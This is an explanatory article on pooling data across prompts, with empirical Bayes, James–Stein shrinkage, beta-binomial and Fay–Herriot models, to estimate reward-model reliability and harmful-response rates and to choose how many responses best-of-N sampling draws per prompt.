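# Pooling data across prompts to judge reward models and choose how many responses to sample

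## What has to be estimated for each prompt, and why is there too little data?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model generates N responses to one prompt (an input to the model), a second model called the reward model scores each response, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This helps because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

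Operators usually pick one N and use it for every prompt. Raman, Asi and Kale argue in *AdaBoN* (2026) that this wastes computation, because some prompts need a few draws and others many. Setting N for each prompt, and deciding how far to trust the scores, requires estimates for that prompt, usually from a handful of draws. The standard statistical remedy for many small samples is to estimate them together, so that the data on each one also inform the estimates for the rest. Health agencies rate hospitals and map disease this way. Pooling makes estimates better on average, but it can make a rare, dangerous prompt look like all the others.

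*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example prompt from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on model responses. The user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The human rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

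Suppose a system draws four responses to this prompt. Three name Ramaphosa and score 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth names Zuma, briefly and confidently, and scores 1.5, so best-of-four sampling returns a response that names the wrong president. The score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the score is meant to measure, which here is a correct and useful answer. Best-of-N sampling picks the response with the highest proxy reward, so it helps the user only to the extent that the two rewards agree. Past some N, extra draws can even make the returned response worse, a pattern that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes as common.

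### Four unknowns

An operator who wants to set N for this prompt, or to decide whether to trust the winner, would like to know four things about it:

- the mean and spread of its proxy rewards
- the gain in proxy reward to expect from one more draw
- the reward model's reliability on it, meaning how well proxy reward orders the responses by true reward
- its failure rate p_i, the probability that one sampled response to prompt i is harmful or wrong

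Scores alone are enough to estimate the mean, the spread and the gain. Estimating reliability and failure rate requires labels for how good the responses actually are, which can come from a person, an answer key or another model.

The simplest quantity is the spread, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the variance of the proxy reward over the language model's responses to the prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses.

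The mean is trickier, because reward models usually learn from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. In the standard model of such choices, the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))), where r is the score. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so, as Liu and colleagues note, the data cannot determine anything else. Adding 5 to every score on one prompt changes neither how well the reward model fits its training data nor which response best-of-N returns. A mean of 3 on one prompt and −2 on another therefore does not necessarily mean that the first has better responses.

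On at least one dataset, however, these offsets carry some information about quality, though nothing in the training guarantees it. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores across all prompts. When they instead subtracted each prompt's mean score before selecting, using a mean estimated from separate responses, the average helpfulness of the selected set fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

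The expected gain from one more draw is E[max(0, R − B)], where B is the best score so far and R is the next score. If the scores come from a continuous distribution, the chance that draw n + 1 beats all n before it is known in advance. It is 1/(n + 1) on any prompt, which is 20% after four draws and 6% after sixteen. The size of the improvement when a draw does win varies from prompt to prompt. It depends on the upper tail of the score distribution, and a few draws show little of that tail.

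Raman and colleagues give a small example of how much such knowledge can help. Two prompts share 50 draws, and each response scores either 1 or 0. On one prompt 95% of responses score 1, and on the other 5% do. If each prompt gets 25 draws, the expected sum of the best score from each prompt is 1.72. If each prompt gets 10 draws and the remaining 30 go to whichever prompt has no success yet, the expected sum is 1.87.

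Reliability is harder to estimate. Razin and colleagues define accuracy on a prompt as the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. Scores alone can't reveal this, however many there are, because the true order could match theirs or reverse it. The spread of the scores doesn't help either, because a reward model can order every pair correctly with tiny gaps between scores or get the order wrong with large ones. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, adds a stricter measure that is closer to what best-of-N sampling requires. This measure, best-of-N accuracy, counts a case as correct only if the preferred response outscores every alternative.

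HelpSteer, for example, has only four responses per prompt, each rated by one annotator. Four responses make six pairs. If the reward model's true accuracy on a prompt is 75%, an estimate from six independent pairs would have a standard error of 18 percentage points, and these pairs are not independent because they share responses. On 57 of the prompts, all four responses have the same rating, which leaves no pair to test.

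Failure rates have the simplest statistics of the four. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each response as an independent trial that fails with a fixed probability for a given model, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). However, a judge still has to label each response as a failure or not, and it can make mistakes. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two language models classified the same responses as refusal, partial answer or compliance, and they agreed on 89.1% of them.

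### At least one event in N draws

If each draw independently produces some event with probability p, then a single draw avoids the event with probability 1 − p, and all N draws avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of the N draws produces the event is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Developers mostly use the formula to calculate the chance of at least one good outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves a problem on 30% of its tries, so ten tries contain at least one correct solution 97% of the time. The formula also applies to harmful responses. A prompt with a failure rate of 5% yields at least one harmful response in 19% of batches of 4, 34% of batches of 8 and 56% of batches of 16.

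Whether a harmful response reaches the user also depends on the reward model. If it always scores harmful responses below safe ones, the user sees harm only when all N draws are harmful, which has probability p^N. If it always scores them above safe ones, one harmful draw is enough, and the probability is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If its scores are unrelated to harm, the probability stays at p. For p = 5% and N = 16, these probabilities are practically zero, 56% and 5%. An operator who knows the failure rate p exactly, but not how reliably the reward model scores safe responses above harmful ones, still cannot tell whether sixteen draws are safer than one.

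### What 4, 8 or 16 draws can show

The natural estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of draws n. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), as a tutorial on repeated yes-or-no trials for Stan, a statistical modelling package, sets out. For a prompt that really fails 10% of the time, this gives:

| Draws (n) | Standard error | Chance of seeing no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95%) after no failures |
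|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 points | 66% | 53% |
| 8 | 11 points | 43% | 31% |
| 16 | 7.5 points | 19% | 17% |

With four or eight draws, the standard error is larger than the failure rate itself. A prompt that fails half the time can still produce four clean responses in a row. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 900 draws.

Safety benchmarks mostly use as few draws per prompt as the top row of this table, or fewer. Broadwater notes that they typically evaluate each prompt once, and calls three or fewer draws shallow. In a calibration run with 100 draws per prompt at each temperature, Broadwater found failures in about 5.5% of responses at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1.0. A prompt with a 5.5% failure rate would produce no failures in three draws 84% of the time.

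Larsen drew 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four models, five at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, a single draw agreed with the verdict from the full set on 92.5% of prompts and misjudged the other 66 or so. That figure probably overstates how well small samples work for estimating rates, because a verdict is coarser than a rate. For example, one request for a copyrighted passage led to 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. Even after 20 draws, the estimated full-compliance rate is 15%, give or take 8 points. Four draws from such a prompt would contain no full answer about half the time.

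More draws would fix this, but they take time. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, study systems that answer users live. Such a system can draw a batch of responses in parallel, but the batch finishes only when its longest response does, and each further batch adds another wait. They allow at most two batches and argue that more would take too long. The labels are even scarcer, since a live system gets scores within seconds but usually gets no verdict on true quality.

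### Each prompt alone, one value for all, or something in between

Suppose an operator has labelled 8 sampled responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Across all prompts, 5% of the responses are failures, but one prompt has 3 failures in 8. There are three ways to estimate that prompt's failure rate.

If the operator uses only the prompt's own data (no pooling), the estimate is 37.5%, with a standard error of 17 points. But if all 1,000 prompts had a true failure rate of 5%, about six would show three or more failures by luck, and a search for the worst prompts would find those six.

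The operator can use one value for all prompts (complete pooling). This gives 5%, which is a very precise estimate of the average failure rate but badly wrong for this prompt if it really fails 40% of the time. *The dark side of the force*, a paper on combining medical trials, raises the same objection about a programme for premature infants at eight sites, where an analysis that assumes one common effect cannot estimate the effect at each site.

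The operator can also take a weighted mix of the prompt's own data and data from the other prompts (partial pooling), which gives an estimate between 5% and 37.5%. Where in that range the estimate should fall depends on the sampling variance, σ², which is the noise in one prompt's own estimate, and the between-prompt variance, τ², which is the spread of the true rates across prompts. In the Stan tutorial's terms, complete pooling corresponds to τ² = 0 and no pooling to an infinite τ². Partial pooling estimates τ² from the data, so all the prompts together determine how far each estimate moves, or shrinks, towards the common value.

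### Which prompts belong together

Partial pooling requires us to judge that the prompts are exchangeable, which no formula can do for us. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, explain the term for medical studies: the true effects may differ, but nothing known beforehand indicates which will be larger. Formally, reshuffling the labels of the true values in any way does not change their joint probability distribution. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* explains the idea in terms of bets. If U and V are exchangeable, U is as likely to be smaller than V as V is to be smaller than U.

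If one prompt asks how long to simmer a stew and another asks how to extract a poison from a plant, almost nobody would bet at even odds on which has the higher rate of harmful responses, even before sampling any. The two prompts are therefore not exchangeable, and this holds whichever one is expected to have the higher rate. Which one that should be is less obvious than it looks. A harmful answer to the stew question is hard to imagine, but developers also train models to refuse requests about poisons, and Larsen found that prompts with blatantly harmful words got slightly more consistent treatment than others.

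The differences can be large even among prompts that all count as harmful. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, the model complied in 45.9% of draws on 112 copyright requests, and on 89% of those prompts fewer than 16 of the 20 draws shared a label. On all 15 prompts about self-harm, at least 16 of the 20 draws shared a label. The groups are rough because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, but a single average across both would not describe either group well.

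Analyzing unlike groups together can produce too many findings in one group and too few in another. In *Simultaneous Inference*, Efron (2008) compared brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children at 15,443 locations. When he analyzed all the locations together, he found 198 where the dyslexic children differed from the others, 189 in the front half of the brain and nine in the back. When he analyzed the halves separately, he found 281 in the front and none in the back.

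When a known factor matters, Higgins and colleagues suggest partial exchangeability, which means treating the cases as exchangeable only after allowing for that factor. For prompts, this could mean pooling poison questions with other poison questions. That leaves less data to borrow, and 15 self-harm prompts are not many for estimating how much such prompts vary. Some prompts will also be unusual in ways that no topic label captures.

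Those are the prompts for which pooling is riskiest. A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, used ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00. Shrinking the noisy measurements towards zero cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine lower values. But for the value at 4.00, the error nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04. If the ten values were measures of danger for ten prompts, shrinking would reduce the average error but worsen the estimate for the only prompt that called for action. The central question about pooling across prompts is when this happens and whether an operator can tell in time.

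## How does shrinkage combine one prompt's data with data from the others?

In partial pooling, the shrinkage weight w is the share of a prompt's estimate that comes from the common value. In the simplest model, the best w can be calculated from the sampling variance σ² and the between-prompt variance τ².

### The shrinkage weight

Let θ_i be the true mean score on prompt i, the average over an unlimited number of draws. The operator sees only y_i, the average over n draws, which equals θ_i plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². If single draws on a prompt have variance s², then σ² = s²/n. Across prompts, the true means have mean μ and variance τ². Suppose for now that the operator knows μ, σ² and τ².

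The estimate mixes the common mean with the prompt's own average:

estimate = wμ + (1 − w)y_i

It can go wrong in two ways. It keeps a fraction 1 − w of the noise in y_i, and it removes a fraction w of the real difference between θ_i and μ. The noise is unrelated to the real difference, so the expected squared error across prompts is

(1 − w)²σ² + w²τ²

Raising w shrinks the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where (1 − w)σ² = wτ², which gives

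w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

At this weight the expected squared error is (1 − w)σ², compared with σ² for the prompt's own average. These results do not require a particular distribution. If the noise and the true means are both normal, the formula also gives the posterior mean, which is the average of θ_i given the data. In that case no other estimate of any form has a lower expected squared error.

Suppose single draws have variance 1, each prompt gets four draws, and τ² is 0.25. Then σ² is 1/4 = 0.25 and w is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. A prompt whose four scores average 1.0 above the common mean gets an estimate of 0.5 above it. Among all prompts with that observed average, the true means average 0.5 above the common mean, and the other 0.5 comes from luck in the draws. Shrinkage reduces the typical error from 0.50 to 0.35.

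With the same variances and other numbers of draws, the weight changes as follows:

| Draws (n) | Sampling variance σ² | Weight on the common mean (w) | Estimate for a prompt observed 1.0 above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

In this example w equals 4/(4 + n), so the common mean carries the same weight as four extra draws. In general it carries the weight of s²/τ² extra draws. If prompts differ little and single draws are noisy, that number can be in the hundreds, and a few draws will barely move an estimate away from the common mean.

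In practice the operator doesn't know μ or τ², but can estimate both from the full set of prompts. The average of all the y_i estimates μ. The variance of the y_i across prompts is about σ² + τ², because it includes both noise and real differences between prompts. The operator can estimate σ² from the scatter of draws within prompts and subtract it to estimate τ². If 1,000 observed averages have a variance of 0.50 and σ² is 0.25, the estimate of τ² is 0.25. If the observed variance is no larger than σ², the estimate of τ² is zero, w is 1, and every prompt gets the common mean. Estimating the prior from the data and then applying Bayes' rule to each prompt is called empirical Bayes.

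For proxy rewards, τ² also includes the arbitrary offset that a reward model can add to all scores on a prompt. Large offsets make prompts look very different, so w is small and there is little pooling, even if the true quality of the responses hardly varies between prompts.

### The James–Stein theorem

Shrinkage also works without any assumption about how the true means vary. When each of m unknown means is measured once, with independent normal noise of known variance 1, the obvious estimate of each mean is its own measurement. *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* (Stein, 1956) showed that for three or more means, some other estimator has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true means are.

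Stein's informal argument for large m starts from S, the sum of the squared measurements. On average, S exceeds the sum of the squared true means by m, because each measurement adds noise with variance 1. The measurements as a group are therefore almost certainly too far from zero, and shrinking them all toward zero by a common factor should help. Any other target also works if the statistician picks it before seeing the data.

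In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula:

estimate_i = (1 − (m − 2)/S) y_i

For m ≥ 3 independent normal measurements with the same known variance, the James–Stein estimator provably has a smaller expected total squared error than the measurements themselves, whatever the true means are. With variance 1, the expected total squared error of the measurements is m. The James–Stein estimator's is 2 if all the true means are zero, and it rises towards m as they move away from zero. With only one or two means, no estimator has a smaller expected error than the measurements for every possible set of true means.

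In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) connect James and Stein's formula to the shrinkage weight w. If the true means come from a normal distribution around zero with variance τ², then (m − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²), which equals w when σ² is 1. James and Stein's estimator is therefore empirical Bayes with the target fixed in advance. To shrink towards the average of the measurements instead, Efron and Morris replace m − 2 with m − 3 and measure S from that average, which requires at least four means.

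Estimating w adds little error if there are many prompts. With τ² = 1, an operator who knew w would have an expected squared error of 0.5 per prompt. By Efron and Morris's formula, the James–Stein estimator has an error of 0.6 with ten prompts and 0.501 with a thousand. But if S is smaller than m − 2, the estimated weight exceeds 1, and every estimate moves past the target. Capping the weight at 1 prevents this and also reduces the expected error.

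Efron and Morris used the method to predict how often 18 baseball players would get a hit during the rest of the 1970 season, after each had batted 45 times. The estimated w was 0.79, so the predictions moved about four fifths of the way to the group average. On a scale where the noise has variance close to 1, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and 15 of the 18 predictions improved. The prediction for Roberto Clemente, whom they had included as an unusually good hitter, got slightly worse. He began at .400, the method predicted .290, and he averaged .346 for the rest of the season.

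The theorem promises less than it may seem to:

- It covers the total error, not the error for each prompt. Stein noted that the overall gain must come with a larger expected error for some components.
- It covers squared error. If the loss is the largest single error instead, Stein wrote, little or no improvement may be possible. An operator who worries most about the one prompt with the worst estimate has a loss of this kind.
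- It guarantees some gain, but the gain can be small. With 1,000 prompts, it is over 99% of the total error if every true mean sits on the target. If the true means are typically three standard errors away, it is about 10%.

The theorem doesn't require the prompts to be exchangeable or even related. In principle, an operator could pool a prompt's mean score with the average height of Norwegians and the price of wheat, after rescaling all three to have equal noise. But these numbers would probably lie far from any target chosen in advance, so pooling them would gain almost nothing. Most of the gain comes from the true means lying close together, which exchangeability makes plausible.

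### Prompts with different numbers of draws

When every prompt has the same sampling variance, shrinkage moves each estimate the same fraction of the way toward the overall mean. The order of the estimates doesn't change, so a list of the ten worst prompts stays the same. Pooling then affects only decisions that depend on the size of an estimate, such as whether it exceeds a threshold.

When some prompts have more draws than others, each prompt has its own variance σ_i² and its own weight w_i = σ_i²/(σ_i² + τ²), so shrinkage can change how the prompts rank. Efron and Morris illustrate this with infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador. One city had 29% more infections than its age mix would predict, but the standard error was 30 points. Its weight was 0.88, and its estimate fell to 3.5% above the prediction. A second city was 21% above the prediction,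 with a standard error of only 4 points. Its weight was 0.10, and its estimate fell only to 19%, which put it ahead of the first city.

The common mean also becomes harder to choose. Averaging over all draws gives more weight to prompts with more draws. Xie, Kou and Brown (2016), in *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Mean Parameters*, warn that such a weighted average may be biased when the true means and the sample sizes are related. A system that draws more responses to prompts that look dangerous creates this relation, and its weighted average would overstate the danger of a typical prompt. Xie and colleagues instead use the plain average over units, which here are prompts.

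They also do not assume a shape for the prior. Their method requires only that a prompt with more draws never gets a larger w than a prompt with fewer. Among weights that meet this condition, it picks those that minimise an unbiased estimate of the total squared error. As the number of prompts grows, no other estimator of this form does better.

### Failure rates

The normal model fits failure rates badly when n is 4 or 8, because most prompts then show no failures and the sampling variance depends on the failure rate. The usual replacement is the beta-binomial model, in which the failure rates p_i follow a beta distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b means the rates lie closer together.

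The beta density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). The probability of k failures in n draws is proportional to p^k(1 − p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives p^(a+k−1)(1 − p)^(b+n−k−1). This is another beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k, so the posterior mean is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore acts like a + b earlier draws, of which a were failures. The shrinkage weight is (a + b)/(a + b + n), which exactly equals σ²/(σ² + τ²) if σ² is the average sampling variance over all prompts.

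Take again the operator who labelled 8 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and found failures in 5% of them. The posterior mean for a single prompt depends heavily on a + b:

| a + b | w | Estimate after 3 failures in 8 | Estimate after 0 failures in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 33.9% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 19.4% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 7.4% | 4.6% |

All three priors have a mean of 5%, so the average failure rate can't settle which one is right. The spread of the counts can. If every prompt failed at the same 5% rate, the 1,000 prompts would show a different pattern from the one they would show if their rates followed a Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution, for which a + b is 10:

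| Failures in 8 draws | Prompts expected if all fail at 5% | Prompts expected under Beta(0.5, 9.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 663 | 732 |
| 1 | 279 | 178 |
| 2 | 51 | 60 |
| 3 or more | 6 | 30 |

Maximum likelihood fits a and b to the whole table. For given a and b, the probability that a prompt has k failures in n draws is C(n, k) · B(a + k, b + n − k)/B(a, b), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n and B is the beta function. The computer multiplies these probabilities over all prompts and searches for the a and b that maximize the product.

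Fitting by moments uses only the mean and variance of the observed rates. If M = a + b and p̄ is the mean rate, the variance of the observed rates across prompts should be p̄(1 − p̄)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)/(M + 1). In the example, luck alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points. If their actual standard deviation is 9.9 points, M is about 10.

Both methods fail if each prompt has only one draw, because n − 1 is then zero and M drops out of the formula. With one yes-or-no result per prompt, the data look the same whether all prompts fail 5% of the time or 5% of prompts always fail. Safety benchmarks that evaluate each prompt once, which Broadwater describes as typical, therefore provide no information about how far to pool. With two draws per prompt, M can be estimated, although the estimate may be rough.

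Some systems choose M by hand. *DIAG* (2026), a method for selecting training data in mathematics, estimates for each topic how often a sampled question produces a usable pair of responses. It sets the prior mean from the overall rate and fixes M at a small constant. This is quick and prevents overreaction to the first few counts, but the strength of the pooling stays at its assumed value regardless of the data.

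*Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which uses beta posteriors to track how reliable an AI agent's skills are, compares the expected squared error of the posterior mean and the raw rate at a fixed true rate. The posterior mean has the lower error when the true rate is in a middle range, but the raw rate can do better near 0 or 1 if the prior doesn't fit. For the Beta(0.5, 9.5) prior and 8 draws, the same calculation gives a range of 0.6% to 31%, so the raw rate has the lower expected squared error for a prompt that fails 40% of the time.

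### Shrinking towards a prediction

So far every prompt has shrunk towards the same value, whether it is about stews or poisons. The simplest alternative is to group the prompts, for example by topic, and pool each group separately. Stein recommended splitting very large problems before applying the method, and Efron and Morris tried this in a simulation with 17 unknown quantities. A single weight reduced the total squared error from 18.9 to 10.2, and separate weights for two groups reduced it to 9.9. But some information, such as a prompt's length, doesn't divide naturally into groups.

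Survey statisticians developed a more flexible method for what they call small-area estimation. *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (2026) defines an "area" as any part of a population, and a small area as one whose own sample is inadequate for a reliable estimate. The standard model dates from 1979, when Robert Fay and Roger Herriot wanted to estimate income per person in small places in the United States. Places with fewer than 1,000 people had too few census respondents for a reliable estimate, and the average for the surrounding county did not reflect differences between places. Fay and Herriot added information from housing data and tax records, according to *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (2025).

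The Fay–Herriot model has two equations, which *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) sets out as

y_i = θ_i + e_i

θ_i = x_i·β + v_i

The first is the same as before, with noise e_i of variance σ_i². In the second, x_i is a list of known facts about area i, called covariates. The coefficients β are the same for every area, and v_i is whatever the covariates fail to explain. The estimate is

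w_i(x_i·β) + (1 − w_i)y_i

Here the regression prediction x_i·β replaces the common mean. The weight is still σ_i²/(σ_i² + τ²), but τ² is now the variance of v_i, the differences that remain after the regression.

For language models, prompts correspond to areas and sampled responses to survey respondents. The covariates could be the prompt's topic, its length, or its embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The prompts then need only be exchangeable after allowing for these covariates, as Higgins and colleagues suggest.

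In the example with four draws, σ² and τ² were both 0.25. If topic and length explain 60% of the variance between prompts, τ² falls to 0.10. w then rises from 0.50 to 0.71, but the expected squared error drops from 0.125 to 0.071 because the estimates shrink towards a more accurate target. Two prompts with the same observed average can now get different estimates. For example, suppose both averages are 1.0 above the overall mean, but the regression predicts 0.8 above the mean for the first prompt and 0.2 below it for the second. Their estimates are then 0.86 and 0.14 above the mean.

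The model also produces an estimate for prompts with no draws, since w is then 1 and the estimate is just the regression prediction. The US Census Bureau has estimated poverty rates this way for counties that its survey didn't reach.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the Fay–Herriot model to AI evaluation results broken down by category. It also covers categories nested within larger ones, with a separate random term at each level. With this structure, the estimate for a prompt about a plant poison could draw first on data from other questions about poisons and then on data from harmful requests in general.

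*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on reasoning under limits on output length, applies shrinkage to success rates. For each question, a predictor estimates the chance that one sample succeeds, and this estimate sets the mean of that question's beta distribution. The remaining parameters come from a likelihood fit to success counts on training questions. One fit uses 1,400 questions, with ten samples for each combination of question and configuration.

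*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses embeddings more crudely, sorting prompts into clusters and giving every prompt in a cluster the same success probability. This is complete pooling within each cluster, so a prompt gets the same estimate as the others in its cluster, however many draws it has. The Fay–Herriot model avoids this by including the prompt-specific effect v_i.

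Covariates help only as far as the regression is right. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation* warns that a wrong regression reduces precision mainly in small categories, which borrow the most. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and a regression with almost as many coefficients as prompts will fit noise along with real differences. A prompt that is dangerous for reasons unrelated to its topic, length or wording will get an ordinary prediction. *Horseshoe Priors* notes that the normal model then shrinks that prompt's estimate by the same fraction as the estimate for a prompt whose average was high by luck.

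### When the prior is itself uncertain

Empirical Bayes estimates μ and τ², or a and b, then treats these estimates as exact. A fully hierarchical model, often called full Bayes, gives these quantities a prior distribution as well. It averages each prompt's posterior over their plausible values, with more weight on values that fit the data better.

Full Bayes and the plug-in method differ mainly in their stated uncertainty. Under full Bayes, the posterior variance for a prompt is the average variance within each version of the prior plus the variance of the estimates between versions. The plug-in method leaves out the variance between versions.

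With a + b fixed at 10, the prompt with three failures in eight has an estimated failure rate of 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Suppose instead that, after seeing all the data, the operator finds 5 and 20 equally plausible values for a + b. The estimates for those values are 25.0% and 14.3%, which average 19.6%, almost the same as before, but the standard deviation rises to 10.8 points. The second calculation should therefore give a higher probability that the true rate exceeds 40%.

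This matters more when there are few prompts. In the normal example, with σ² and τ² both 0.25, the estimate of τ² has a standard error of about 0.02 with 1,000 prompts. With 15 prompts, the number of self-harm prompts in Larsen's data, the standard error is 0.19, and the estimate is zero about 7% of the time even though the true value is 0.25. In those cases, empirical Bayes sets w to 1, gives all 15 prompts the same estimate and reports no uncertainty about the differences between them. A full Bayesian model with a sensible prior on τ² still allows for differences between the prompts.

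Statisticians can also correct the intervals while keeping the simple estimator. In *Interval estimation for empirical bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator*, Morris derived intervals for the James–Stein estimator from a vague prior on the unknown quantities. In one application, they were 37% shorter than the usual intervals and still contained the true values more often than their stated rate. For small-area models, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports that full Bayes generally gives better-calibrated intervals than plug-in methods, meaning that the share containing the true value is closer to the stated rate.

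The traditional argument for empirical Bayes was that it took less computation, but *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) argues that with modern methods, full Bayes takes almost no extra computation. An operator might still use the plug-in version in a live system, since it can compute (a + k)/(a + b + n) instantly and refit a and b overnight. Full Bayes, however, corrects only for uncertainty within the model the operator chose. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* points out that in the usual small-area models, one between-area variance controls how strongly every area's estimate shrinks. Full Bayes averages over plausible values of that variance, but an unusual prompt still shares it with all the others.

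## How much does pooling improve estimates for single prompts?

To measure the gain from pooling, researchers usually draw far more responses per prompt than would be practical in normal use, treat the average as the true value, and check how close estimates from a few draws come to it. In the most direct measurement so far, pooling cut the average squared error by 39% with two draws per prompt and by 13% with eight. Most other studies make estimates for larger units, such as topics or whole benchmarks, and they rarely report errors on the worst cases.

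### Shrinking mean rewards during training

The 39% figure comes from reinforcement learning, where a language model generates responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mostly used problems with checkable answers, so a correct response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. In their main mathematics runs, each training step uses 64 prompts with four responses each.

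A correct answer to an easy problem deserves less credit than a correct answer to a hard one. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from each reward, usually the mean reward on that prompt. A mean over four responses is noisy, and the noise passes into the training update. Zeng and colleagues reduce this noise by shrinking each prompt's mean towards the batch mean.

Including a response's own reward in its baseline would bias the update. Each response contributes (reward − baseline) × ∇log P(response), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The average of ∇log P over all possible responses is zero, because it equals the gradient of their total probability, which is always 1. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response therefore leaves the average update unchanged. But an ordinary mean includes the response's own reward, so a good response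 would raise its own baseline and contribute less to the update.

The remedy is to calculate each response's baseline without using that response. The baseline mixes the mean of the other three responses to the prompt with the mean of the other 63 prompts, and the shrinkage weight also comes from those 63. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the other prompts average 0.4, and the weight on that average is 0.25. For each correct response, the other three average 1/3, so the baseline is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.60 for each wrong response. No baseline depends on the response it applies to, so the update stays unbiased even though the baseline is biased towards the batch mean.

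Zeng and colleagues measured the error of baselines computed from two, four or eight responses against each prompt's true mean, which they estimated from 128 responses. They did this on 20 random batches of 64 prompts and compared the pooled baseline with the same leave-one-out mean without pooling. For the gradient, they used a reference computed from 128 prompts with 256 responses each. The accuracy figures below come from a separate experiment, in which they trained a smaller model on school mathematics five times per setting.

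| Responses per prompt | Reduction in squared error of baseline | Reduction in squared error of gradient | Test accuracy, unpooled → pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.4% | 12.5% | 54.5% → 55.2% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 8.6% | 56.3% → 57.3% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 5.7% | 58.3% → 58.9% |

The gradient improves less than the baseline because much of its noise comes from which responses the model happens to generate, and a better baseline removes only part of that noise. During four full training runs, the estimated variance of the gradient fell by 11% to 67%.

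A slightly different formula might reduce the error further. Zeng and colleagues measure the spread between prompts from the raw averages without subtracting the sampling noise, so the noise counts twice in the denominator of the weight. If the noise and the true spread are equal, the best weight is 1/2, but their formula gives about 1/3. That still reduces the squared error by 44%, compared with 50% for the best weight.

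All these errors are averages over a batch, and pooling probably worsens the estimates for some prompts. If the model never solves a prompt, the prompt's own mean is always right, and any pooling moves the estimate away from the truth. With four responses, a weight of 0.25 and a batch mean of 0.4, pooling increases the expected squared error for prompts that the model solves less than about 5% or more than about 89% of the time.

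This matters little in training, because a poor baseline for one prompt adds noise to the update but no bias, and the noise averages out over many steps. When an operator uses the same estimate to make a decision about that prompt, the error doesn't average out.

### The chance of at least one success

Benchmarks for coding and mathematics often report Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct, averaged over all tasks. When it counts failures instead of correct responses, this average shows why even an estimate for a whole dataset can need pooling.

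Suppose the true failure rates of the earlier 1,000 prompts, which have eight labelled responses each and an average failure rate of 5%, follow the Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution. About 40% of the prompts will then produce at least one failure in 16 new draws. Putting each prompt's raw failure rate into 1 − (1 − p)^16 and averaging the results gives 25%, because this assumes that a prompt with no failures in eight draws can never fail. Using the average rate of 5% for every prompt gives 56%. Fitting a beta distribution to the counts and averaging the formula over it gives 40%, provided the fit is good.

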